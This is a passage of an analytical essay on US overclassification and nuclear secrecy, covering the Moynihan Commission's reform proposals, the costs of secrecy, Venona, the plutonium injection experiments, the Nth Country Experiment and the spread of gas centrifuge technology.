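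It is harder to assess how often officials classify information to avoid embarrassment. In 1993 Senator John Kerry described thousands of classified documents about missing American servicemen, and said he thought no more than a couple of hundred pages still mattered. More often than not, he said, officials had used secrecy "to hide negative political information". The Center for American Progress pointed to the Army's 2004 report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which was marked Secret. The Coolidge Committee found no cases of classification being used to hide embarrassing information. Deliberate concealment is probably much rarer than overclassification out of habit, but officials would also try hardest to hide it from an inquiry.

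The oversight office could do little about this. It could complain, but the agencies decided whether to act, and its director described the job as "overseeing agency oversight". It did not review any agency's classified documents on site between 1994 and late 1996, and it had issued only one formal report on an abuse of classification.

Removing a needless marking takes far more effort than adding one. In 1956 an official usually had to consult the office that had created a secret document before releasing it, and then notify everyone who had a copy. The Coolidge Committee observed that few offices could keep up with this work, since the department was also trying to reduce its administrative staff. Unsure officials therefore had good reason to leave a marking in place.

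### The case for caution

Combest, a member of the Moynihan Commission, defended secrecy in *Protecting National Security Secrets in a "Culture of Openness"*. He accepted that the government classified too much and kept it secret for too long, but if the system had to lean one way, he wanted it to "err on the side of secrecy". A careless release might get an informant killed, and foreign sources may stop talking to a government that cannot keep its promises.

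Combest worried most about releasing documents in bulk. A reviewer may find nothing harmful on any single page, but a foreign intelligence service can read thousands of pages together and might work out what Americans wanted to know, how they usually collected it and perhaps who told them. The government made the same argument from compilation against *The Progressive*. The Coolidge Committee had been less worried, concluding that a compilation of unclassified facts probably just saved an enemy some time. The risk surely depends on the subject. A pattern in reports from a single embassy could identify a person, whereas a pattern in old supply records is unlikely to.

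Successful secrets also leave less evidence than needless ones. Historians can publish a needlessly classified document once the government releases it, but they may never hear about an operation that worked because nobody found out. The Moynihan Commission listed wartime codebreaking, the development of spy planes and the diplomacy before President Nixon's 1972 visit to China as successes of secrecy, but noted that most of the more recent wartime examples were still classified. A collection of declassified documents will therefore tend to make secrecy look worse than it was.

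Hindsight adds to the problem. Kean read intelligence about a plot that had already happened. A report that revealed how the government was tracking a terrorist in 2000 might have been harmless by 2004 because the terrorist was dead. That would be a reason to consider declassifying the report, but it would not show that anyone had been wrong to classify it. The same is true of Kerry's files and of the historical records for which Blanton found the 90 percent estimate especially accurate. They were often judging whether secrecy had lasted too long, which is one kind of overclassification, but they could not easily tell whether it had been needless from the start.

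The argument for caution is strongest for new information about people, methods and weapons, and becomes much weaker as the information ages or becomes widely known. It doesn't justify keeping the family-day memo or the shark report secret, or explain why one reviewer gave opposite answers within days.

### What became of the Moynihan recommendations

The commission's main proposal was a law allowing classification only where there was a "demonstrable need" for it. Executive orders had changed so often that some officials waited for the next president instead of obeying the current one. The commission thought a statute would be more stable and would give officials "grounds for saying No" when colleagues wanted something kept secret.

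Moynihan and Helms introduced the bill in the Senate in May 1997, and Combest and another commissioner, Lee Hamilton, introduced it in the House. The Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders both supported it. In June 1998 a Senate committee approved a rewritten version, which would have required officials to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest but barred courts from reviewing their decisions. Combest had warned that lawmakers might dilute the proposal until it achieved nothing, but Congress never passed it.

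Other recommendations did better, usually through executive orders:

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Weigh the costs of secrecy and the public benefit of disclosure before classifying | The current order requires officials to identify damage, but not to weigh it against these |
| End secrecy after 10 years unless the agency justifies more, and after 30 years in nearly all cases | No law, but the current order sets broadly similar limits, with exemptions |
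| Create a National Declassification Center | President Obama created it in 2009, but agencies kept control over their own secrets |
| Narrow the protection of intelligence "sources and methods" | No CIA director had issued the necessary directive by 2016 |
| Train derivative classifiers and make them identify themselves | President Obama's 2009 order requires both |

Blanton told Congress that most of the recommendations "never happened". That is fair about the proposed statute but a little harsh about the other recommendations. The declassification centre exists, for example, though he complained that a single classified word could still keep a whole document closed. The commission was partly responsible for this, because it had promised that the centre would not override the agencies.

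A statute would not necessarily have reduced secrecy, as the Atomic Energy Act shows. The commission's bill would have helped because of its test and its time limits. A president could also put both in an executive order, but if they were in a law, the next president could not remove them without Congress.

### The 2026 proposals

In September 2026 Lauren Harper took up the commission's case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's reform plan. She wants Congress to write the classification rules, starting with the old "demonstrable need" test, and to set up a task force under the oversight office to define "damage to the national security" more strictly. Her other proposals try to change the incentives and the capacity to release old records:

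- Agencies that habitually overclassify would face financial penalties, which their senior leaders would bear, and staff who successfully challenged a marking could receive awards.
- Agencies would count their decisions in a standard way and publish annual audits.
- Each agency would calculate what secrecy costs it and put 10 percent of that amount into declassification.
- The National Archives would get twice its present budget and the power to declassify other agencies' old records in its custody.

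The penalties and awards would address the problem that the Coolidge Committee identified seventy years ago, that nobody is penalized for needless secrecy. But penalties require a fair measure of overclassification. If auditors only checked whether documents followed the classification guides, agencies could avoid fines by writing broader guides. Auditors would also have to question the guides themselves, which would require subject experts who do not answer to the agency.

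The 10 percent rule would be easier to enforce. Blanton put annual spending on secrecy at over $16 billion in 2016, so the rule would have provided at least $1.6 billion for declassification. But money alone would not end the delays as long as several agencies could each block the same document. Harper's proposal to let the Archives decide would remove that obstacle for old records, and it goes further than the Moynihan Commission did.

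## What overclassification costs

Lauren Harper's plan to spend 10 percent of the cost of secrecy on declassification depends on agencies knowing that cost, and mostly they don't. The last government-wide total is for fiscal year 2017, and it includes spending on necessary secrets as well as needless ones. Other harms, such as bad decisions and slower research, are even harder to measure.

### The bill for the whole system

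In the 1990s Congress ordered two surveys of what agencies spent on classification. According to the Moynihan Commission, agencies reported spending about $2.7 billion in 1995, not counting the CIA, which did not release its figures. Industry's costs were even less certain. In 1989 an aerospace trade association put them at $13.8 billion by scaling up data from 14 large firms. An estimate for 1995, based on 23 companies, was just over $2.9 billion. The end of the Cold War can hardly explain a fall of almost 80 percent, so the two industry estimates probably covered different costs.

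| Year | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2000 | $4.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2005 | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2008 | $8.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2013 | $11.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2017 | $18.4 billion | $1.5 billion |

The figures for 2000 come from Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, those for 2005 from the Federation of American Scientists' *Costs of Secrecy Skyrocket*, and those from 2008 onwards from the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*.

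Some of the growth has nothing to do with secrecy. In its *1997 Annual Report*, the oversight office attributed the government's increase largely to better estimates, and the totals include the intelligence agencies only from 2013. Reported government spending still rose by 58 percent between 2013 and 2017, although the office admitted that it could not audit the agencies' data.

Nearly all the money goes to protecting existing secrets. In 2017 the government spent $6.59 billion on secure computer systems, $5.45 billion on security management and planning, $2.63 billion on physical security and $2.14 billion on personnel security, which includes background checks. It spent $388 million on managing classification decisions and $103 million on declassification. In 1997 agencies had spent $150 million on declassification, nearly 5 percent of a much smaller budget. By 2017 its share had fallen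 to just over half a percent.

There has been no comparable total since. In the *2019 ISOO Annual Report*, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office announced an end to "outdated and ineffective" data collections. The office then waived its cost form for 2020 because of the pandemic, according to its *FY 2020 ISOO Reporting Requirements Update* (2020). It kept asking agencies about individual costs. They reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022 and just under $300 million in 2023. The office thought agencies were probably counting differently each year, and in its *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) it called the estimating process "useless". It reported a figure of $983 million for the next year.

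Even a perfect total would not show what overclassification costs, because most of the spending does not depend on the number of documents. Multiplying $18.4 billion by one of the estimates of the share of secrets that are needless would therefore give the wrong answer. If an agency declassified half the papers in a vault, it would still need the vault, the guards and the cleared staff. Quist notes that declassified papers often stay in the same storage. Real savings come when an agency can close a secure room or stop vetting people for a job.

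The totals also miss some costs. Quist cites an estimate that security can account for up to half the cost of a secret development project, though he says nobody has measured such indirect costs well. He compares declassification to industrial waste disposal, a cost that manufacturers long ignored when setting prices. In 1996 some agencies put the cost of checking old documents line by line at a dollar or more per page. At that price, reviewing the government's 1.5 billion pages of old secret records would have cost at least $1.5 billion. Bulk review cost about seven cents a page in 1992, but it led to the accidental release of nuclear documents in the 1990s.

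### What Truman knew about Venona

Senator Moynihan's best-known example of a decision made in ignorance concerns President Truman and Soviet spies. In February 1943 Carter Clarke, an Army intelligence officer, ordered a small team to study coded Soviet diplomatic cables, a programme later known as Venona. He wanted to know whether Stalin was seeking a separate peace with Germany, according to Haynes and Klehr's *Venona*. The code was unbreakable in theory, but Moscow had used some of its code pads twice under the pressure of war, and by 1946 the Army had begun to read the messages. They revealed Soviet agents inside the American government.

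Truman dismissed the public accusations against officials such as Alger Hiss of the State Department and Harry Dexter White of the Treasury, both of whom appear under cover names in the Venona decrypts. Moynihan concluded that nobody had told the President about Venona. He believed that if the truth had been known, the Democrats would not have defended Hiss and the country would have avoided Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists.

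Moynihan relied on an FBI memo from October 1949. According to the memo, an admiral wanted to inform Truman and the head of the CIA, but Clarke, by then a general, "vehemently disagreed". General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke but said he would take responsibility for advising the President if the contents demanded it. The memo does not show whether Bradley ever did.

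Historians have not settled whether Truman knew about Venona. Weinstein, who had researched Soviet espionage in Moscow's archives, repeats Moynihan's claim as fact in *The Cult of Secrecy*. But Steven Aftergood found later FBI memos showing that in October 1950 the Bureau sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" report that identified White as a spy. Michael Warner, the CIA's deputy historian, discussed these memos in the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000). He accepted that Venona material had reached the White House but thought Truman had probably not heard about it, because he had found no trace of it at the Truman Library and the President was busy that autumn with the Korean War and an attempt on his life.

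Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued the opposite in a 2002 book, writing that Clarke told Truman about the codebreaking in June 1945, that Bradley later kept him informed, and that Truman did not want to believe it. The columnist Robert Novak checked their footnotes for the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003) and found that all the details came from one retired codebreaker, Oliver Kirby, who had never spoken to Truman. White House records show that Clarke met Truman that June, but not what they discussed.

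Moynihan may have been right, but he stated as fact something the documents leave open. They support the narrower criticism that the Army guarded its source so closely that the White House received, at best, a conclusion without the evidence for it. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had been sending Truman allegations about White since 1945, and Truman had ignored them. A report that hid its source would have looked like another of Hoover's allegations.

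Venona is also an awkward example of overclassification, because a programme that was reading Soviet messages deserved to be secret. If there was a mistake in the 1940s, it was in who could see the results. The case for calling it overclassification is stronger for later years. As Aftergood pointed out in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), the Soviet Union knew about Venona by the late 1940s, but the American public did not see the decrypts until 1995, after decades of argument about whether Hiss and Julius Rosenberg had been spies. Aftergood saw no valid security reason for the delay. That may go slightly too far, since the Soviets could have known about the programme without knowing which messages the Americans had read. But the work ended in 1980, and the last fifteen years of secrecy are hard to defend.

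### Warnings before September 11

The 9/11 Commission found a similar problem on a larger scale, which Aftergood described for the Center for American Progress. American intelligence agencies learned in the 1990s that al-Qaeda had plans to hijack aircraft. They included this in the President's Daily Brief, a secret summary for the President and a few others, but did not share it widely with the rest of the government. Aftergood thought that wider circulation might have led to permanent changes in airport and airline security.

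The 9/11 Commission blamed the need-to-know rule. The rule works only if someone can predict who will need a piece of information, and an aviation official can't ask for a report without knowing it exists. The commission wanted agencies to feel a duty to share what they collected instead of treating it as their property. It also suggested that public opinion and a president's options might have been different if Americans had known more about al-Qaeda.

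Nobody can show that sharing the hijacking report more widely would have prevented the attacks, though the failure to share it is much better established. The report stands out in hindsight, but officials at the time would have received it alongside many other warnings.

Poor sharing and overclassification are separate problems, since an agency can classify a report correctly and still send it to too few people. But they make each other worse, because every needlessly high marking shuts out readers with only a lower clearance. In its report to the President for 2017, the oversight office was still warning that too much classification hindered the sharing of information about threats.

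### Effects on nuclear research

Few people dispute that secrecy slows science, but most of the evidence in the nuclear field is the opinion of scientists and officials. Even General Groves, who thought security was more important, told senators in 1946 that scientists did better work when they knew more about related fields. A research manager at one of the nuclear weapons laboratories later said that unclassified fields made far more progress than classified ones, though the unclassified fields may also have been easier or had more people working on them.

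The most obvious effect of overclassification is duplicated work. In the spring of 1939, before nuclear secrecy began, groups in the United States, France and the Soviet Union independently measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, within a few weeks of each other. If three laboratories can make the same discovery that quickly, hiding it mostly forces people to repeat the experiment. Secrecy is partly meant to make rivals spend time and money this way, but it does the same to friendly laboratories, and nobody has a good estimate of how much work they have repeated.

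Secret research also gets less criticism. Any expert can examine a published paper, but a classified report may never reach anyone who knows enough to find its mistakes. Studies of how laboratories communicate offer some evidence for this. In open research, well-connected scientists picked up ideas from outside and passed them on to colleagues in conversation. The studies found no such go-betweens in classified research, where information moved mostly through written reports.

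Quist's clearest example of a damaging mistake is naval rather than nuclear. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy, deciding in great secrecy, chose an inferior system for aiming its guns, and this hurt it at the Battle of Jutland three years later.

Secrecy also hurt recruitment, according to the people responsible for it. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in 1949 that it had trouble staffing its projects because many scientists thought they would never be able to publish. In 1970 the Defense Science Board's task force on secrecy found that laboratories doing highly secret work were finding it increasingly hard to attract the most brilliant people. By then the Vietnam War had made weapons research unpopular at many universities, so secrecy was probably not the only cause. Some scientists, however, liked the secret work. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, claimed that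 the best people would leave the weapons laboratories if the government stopped nuclear testing.

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample, since it built a bomb in a few years under extreme secrecy. Quist's explanation is that it employed most of the world's leading experts, so the people best able to use and criticise the results were already inside the project. That's convincing, and it implies that secrecy does the most damage when much of the relevant talent is outside the secret program.

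The evidence that secrecy delayed civilian use is weaker. Civilian reactor technology was not fully open until 1959, and the government stopped private work on gas centrifuges in 1967, but these dates do not show how much sooner anyone would have built a better reactor or a cheaper enrichment plant without these restrictions. The best comparison is electronics. In 1946 the government decided to release its wartime research on microwaves and computers, and the 1970 task force believed that this had significantly increased the American lead in both. But those fields had many commercial uses and many firms ready to exploit them, which was less true of reactors in 1946.

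### The human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how the body excretes it, so that they could protect the workers who handled it. They told most of the patients little or nothing.

Keeping plutonium secret made sense during the war, but by 1947 officials also wanted to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. That April Colonel O. G. Haywood, writing for the Commission, instructed that any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" be withheld and classified Secret. In 1995 an advisory committee that President Clinton had appointed to investigate the experiments concluded that fear of embarrassment and legal liability had been among the reasons for the secrecy.

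This is unusually good evidence, because officials who classify something to avoid a lawsuit rarely write down that reason. It proves that officials in the nuclear programme deliberately concealed information, but not how often. The harm is also unusually clear, because patients who did not know about the injections could not complain, sue or ask a doctor what the plutonium might do to them. All 18 had died by the time the committee reported.

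Other losses of accountability are more diffuse. Quist thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout from weapons tests probably did a lot to destroy the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility in the 1950s and 1960s. He also mentions the 1960 presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy accused the government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this, but the governing party's candidate could not use it. Kennedy won very narrowly. It was reasonable to keep the flights secret, so the example shows that even justified secrecy can mislead voters.

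Secrecy can protect officials in court as well. In 1988 and 1989 prosecutors dropped some of the charges against Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because the documents they needed were classified. People who sue for the release of documents have seldom succeeded either. Judges can examine classified records, but they usually defer to the agency. Up to 1986, no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a ruling against an agency's claim that documents were classified. Restricted Data falls under a separate exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, for information that another law keeps secret. Courts have tended to examine claims under this exemption even less closely, although Quist noted signs that the two standards were converging.

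Overclassification also damages the historical record. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, had his private journal cleared with almost no deletions before he left. Years later, Energy Department reviewers cut many passages from it, including his account of taking his children trick-or-treating. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on declassification, was still pursuing the release of important records about the September 11 attacks 24 years afterwards, according to its *CY2025 Report to Congress*.

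Moynihan also blamed secrecy for the spread of conspiracy theories. He noted that three quarters of Americans suspected that government agencies were involved in President Kennedy's assassination. Secrecy probably encourages such beliefs, but a poll can't show that it causes them, and people also believe in conspiracies that involve no classified documents.

### Whether too many secrets weaken protection

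Critics of overclassification often argue that it harms security. Moynihan judged that "unless secrecy is reduced, it cannot be protected". If this is true, it is the most important harm, because even someone who cares only about protecting secrets should want fewer of them.

Overclassification could make important secrets less safe in several ways. People who see trivial documents marked Secret may stop taking the marking seriously, as the Coolidge Committee reported in 1956. More secrets also require more people with clearances, and Moynihan counted some three million in the 1990s. If each cleared person had the same small chance of leaking something, halving their number would halve the expected leaks. The gain would be smaller for the most sensitive secrets, since few of the people who lost their clearances would have had access to them. Guards, inspectors and secure computers are also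 limited, so an agency that uses them to protect everything has fewer for the secrets that matter.

Leaks by senior officials add to the cynicism. The Moynihan Commission described how someone gave the *Washington Times* a top-secret CIA report on strains in Russia's control of its nuclear weapons. The disclosure helped supporters of a costly missile defence system. Junior staff who see their superiors treat secrecy as a political tool have less reason to respect it.

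All of this is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. The Coolidge Committee relied on interviews, and the Moynihan Commission quoted its verdict forty years later without testing it. A proper test would compare offices that overclassify a lot with similar offices that do not, and check which lose more real secrets. The oversight office's inspections come closest, but they examine paperwork rather than losses of secrets. Of the 38 classification guides it reviewed for its 2023 report, 34 percent did not properly state which level applied to each piece of information. Staff using such a guide could easily underclassify as well as overclassify. But the office did not examine whether having more secrets led to worse guides.

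The argument applies best to carelessness and casual leaks, and least well to espionage. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of informants to Moscow, knew exactly which secrets mattered. Needless secrecy might slow a spy down slightly by making valuable documents harder to find among worthless ones. A government that cut its secrets by half should expect more careful handling of the rest and lower security costs, but it would still need to catch spies like Ames.

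### Costs that outlast the secret

The inequality in the first section used a single number, *C*, for the cost of keeping a harmless item secret. It is more accurate to split it up:

*C* = *kt* + *R* + *L*

Here *k* is the yearly cost of keeping the item secret, *t* is the number of years, *R* is the cost of reviewing it for release, and *L* is the loss that release cannot repair. The yearly cost covers storage, protection, and the inconvenience to people who could have used the information, and it ends when the secrecy ends. The government pays *R* once, and can avoid most of it by letting secrets expire automatically.

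*L* is usually close to zero. For example, the Navy did no lasting harm by classifying an old report on shark attacks. But *L* is very large in a few cases, and it tends to grow with time. Scientists can use a result once it is open, but they do not get back the years they spent repeating it. An election result stands even if voters later learn what was withheld from them. Lost trust may recover slowly, although releasing something shameful can lower it further at first.

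In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren treated *L* as small when he reasoned that someone could later correct a wrongful ban. That was fairly reasonable for a magazine article that came out about eight months late. It would have been badly wrong for the plutonium patients, who had died by the time their families could learn the truth in the 1990s.

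## What nuclear secrecy protected

Secrecy would have been worth all these drawbacks if it had kept one hostile government from building a nuclear bomb, or even delayed it by several years. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later it has nine. Even William Burr, whose job at the National Security Archive is to get nuclear documents released, wrote in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) that it was hard to fault officials for being extremely careful with weapon designs.

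For nuclear secrets, *H* in the inequality from the first section is so large that secrecy can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. But it does have to work sometimes, so the defence of nuclear secrecy needs examples of someone who was delayed by lacking a secret.

### The graphite measurements

The best example comes from before the government had any nuclear secrets. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to hold back their results on fission. Under his plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who made a discovery first, but would ask the editors to delay printing them. The plan failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the French group under Frédéric Joliot, but in 1940 Szilard and others withheld several papers.

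Quist thinks the most important of these was probably a report on carbon. The kind of reactor the physicists had in mind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The report indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would be excellent, and the Americans built their reactor programme around it. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and rejected graphite. They turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never had enough for key experiments.

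Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is plausible because a published figure that contradicted their own would have given them a reason to measure again. But building a bomb takes much more than a working reactor. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that the German government was not convinced during the war that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Secrecy may have kept Germany from building a working reactor without affecting whether it got a bomb.

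The episode is also poor evidence for the born-secret rule. A few scientists chose particular papers to delay, for a particular reason, six years before the Atomic Energy Act.

### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

The Manhattan Project's secrecy was much stricter, but Soviet intelligence knew about Western bomb research by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a courier a description and diagram of the bomb that the Americans tested the following month. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

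Secrecy had failed against the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival. Klaus Fuchs had authorized access to the Manhattan Project's secrets, so a rule about what outsiders could publish would not have stopped him from passing them on.

Fuchs's spying also provides a rare test of how much secret documents help whoever obtains them. The Soviet designers decided to copy the American bomb and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, maintained that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments they had to do. Officials questioned why Khariton needed so many people when he first asked for 70, but he eventually needed many times that number.

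Khariton had reason to play down a spy's part in his achievement. The Soviet Union had to create a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, which might have taken most of the four years regardless of what the designers knew. The stolen documents and the published Smyth Report gave the Soviets the confidence to try fewer methods at once than the Americans had. Espionage surely saved them money and mistakes, but nobody knows how much time it saved.

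### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began testing how far a country could get in designing a nuclear weapon without classified information. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might follow the first few nuclear powers. The project was supposed to last a year but took three, ending in April 1967.

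The laboratory let the designers communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the final report, worried that they would pick up hints from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (National Security Archive, 2025). The designers also needed "Q" clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be born secret.

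The experiment's published conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. It is less clear that the design would have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that officials had blacked out nearly everything that might settle the question. In one surviving fragment, two reviewers called confidence in the bomb's predicted power "unwarranted". The best evidence that it would have worked was Dobson's memory of Frank telling the designers that their bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

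Documents that the Archive published in January 2025 strengthen the case somewhat. Frank told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design workable. But nobody built the bomb, so the claim that it would have worked remains the opinion of officials, including Frank, who edited the report.

The designers were not typical either. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could use the laboratory's computers. They also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on reactors and explosives. The experiment therefore can't show how much protection secrecy gave in 1945. It suggests that by 1967 a capable country could have worked out the remaining secrets of basic bomb design with about three person-years of work by good physicists.

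The experiment's report estimated that the plants needed to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. Three years of a physicist's time, even at a generous $20,000 a year, would have cost a thousandth as much as building the plants.

The Energy Department still withholds the list of public works that the designers read. This has some logic, since the designers succeeded and a newcomer could learn from their list which sources to trust. But in *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein told Gizmodo that it felt "rather silly" to censor so heavily an experiment whose whole point was that such secrecy would not stop a country from designing a weapon.

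### Skills that documents do not carry

Frank said that a spy's stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about the bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi call this understanding "tacit knowledge". They define it, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how.

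MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes. They found that scientists had repeatedly underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years after the first plans for Los Alamos, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

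If documents carried most of the necessary knowledge, countries that started with a design should have been much faster than countries that did not. The first five programmes do not show this:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Fuchs's description and diagram |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
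| France | 1955 | 1960 | No sign that it copied a design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some Soviet training and papers, but no full design |

Britain is the most surprising case. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they later helped write a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had left him with an outstanding memory of the work. The British still needed five years to build a bomb, the same as France, and their design differed from the American one.

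Later programmes had similar trouble. American officials said China had given Pakistan a detailed bomb design, but the Pakistanis reportedly spent several years learning to make part of it work. Iraq bought a lot of specialised equipment but still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that each of these countries also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates do not isolate the time spent on design. They also note that some of the weapon designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a motive to say that written knowledge was inadequate. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accepted that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

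Even so, tacit knowledge weakens the case for keeping designs secret. A country without the skills gets less out of a stolen document, and a country with the skills can probably work out much of the document for itself. Design secrecy is most useful against countries somewhere in between. (Model weights are different, because a stolen copy runs without its maker's skill.)

### The spread of the gas centrifuge

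Keeping the methods for making bomb material secret should be more useful than keeping bomb designs secret, because the material is harder to get than a design. The main test of this idea is the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium.

According to Kemp's *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), the United States led gas centrifuge development at first but dropped it during the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union put captured scientists to work on centrifuges, including the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, who helped overcome problems the Americans had been unable to solve. After his release, Zippe came to the University of Virginia, where he worked on an unclassified project to reconstruct what he had learned in the Soviet Union.

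In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, warned the Atomic Energy Commission that a small hidden centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult to build". It thought an industrial country such as Sweden could be making bomb material in about five years, and that a country with little industry could, with foreign help, be doing so in about eight.

*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States then persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research. Few of those involved expected classification to achieve much. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for someone to build inefficient but working centrifuges. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, thought that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". The negotiations leaked, and a front-page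 story in the *New York Times* that October helped make the centrifuge's potential known worldwide.

By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information about nuclear weapons. But the Atomic Energy Act could not control centrifuge technology in Europe, where Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole it in the 1970s. His network later supplied it to Iran and North Korea.

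The agreement may still have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat. If Union Carbide was right, several countries could have had centrifuge plants for weapons by 1968, and as far as anyone knows no new nuclear power emerged that way in the 1960s. But Union Carbide may have been too pessimistic. The company itself noted in its report that nobody seemed to have run even two centrifuges connected together. Khan also needed equipment as well as stolen plans, and Burr stresses the secret purchasing networks that supplied it.

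In the long run, secrecy did not contain centrifuge technology. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) quotes a study by R. Scott Kemp, according to which at least twenty countries have built or acquired centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argued that nearly every country could by then build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. According to MIT News, he also found that existing controls would not have stopped past programmes.

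### Why so few countries have the bomb

Most of the twenty countries with centrifuge technology do not have nuclear weapons, so something other than a lack of technical knowledge must be holding them back. Kemp concluded that governments should pay more attention to why countries want a bomb.

The small number of nuclear powers is not enough to show that secrecy worked. If fifty countries could afford a bomb and nine have one, the other forty-one may have been able to learn how to build one but not wanted to, or they may have wanted one but been unable to learn how. Secrecy would have made no difference in the first case and a large difference in the second. Kennedy's forecast does not help to distinguish the two, because he was warning of a danger, not calculating what would happen without secrecy.

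Factors other than secrecy could also explain why few countries have nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium, processing plants, many kinds of specialist, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project, as Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. Some have relied on an ally's weapons. Force has also played a part, as in 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that might have supplied plutonium for a bomb. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then gave them up, which secrecy does not explain.

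Enriched uranium is scarce, however, partly because governments restricted knowledge of how to make it. A country that has to develop its own centrifuges spends years on work that inspectors or spies might notice, and other governments can use that time to apply pressure. This is a much better argument for protecting enrichment technology than for protecting the basic idea of a bomb, which by the 1960s was no longer much of an obstacle.

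### What the born-secret rule added

Most of the important nuclear secrets came from government laboratories and their contractors, so the ordinary classification system could have covered them. It could also have covered the Nth Country design, because Livermore was paying the designers. The born-secret rule must therefore help mainly by covering private work, or by protecting information before an official has looked at it.

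There are few known examples. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who later gave evidence against *The Progressive*. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, so his secrecy obligations might have covered the material, but they would not have bound the magazine. The four centrifuge companies of the 1960s also stopped work when the Commission asked them to, but their agreements with it already bound them to secrecy.

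Fear of breaking the rule may also have kept people from writing dangerous things, though nobody can count how often. But the same fear kept scientists in the 1950s from publishing harmless work, and that loss is just as hard to measure.

The clearest example came much later, on June 26, 2001, when the Energy Secretary declared that certain privately produced information about SILEX, an Australian method of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. This was the first such decision under the department's 1998 regulation. The American partner, a private company called USEC, had just abandoned a laser programme that had cost more than $2 billion over 27 years, according to Acton in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

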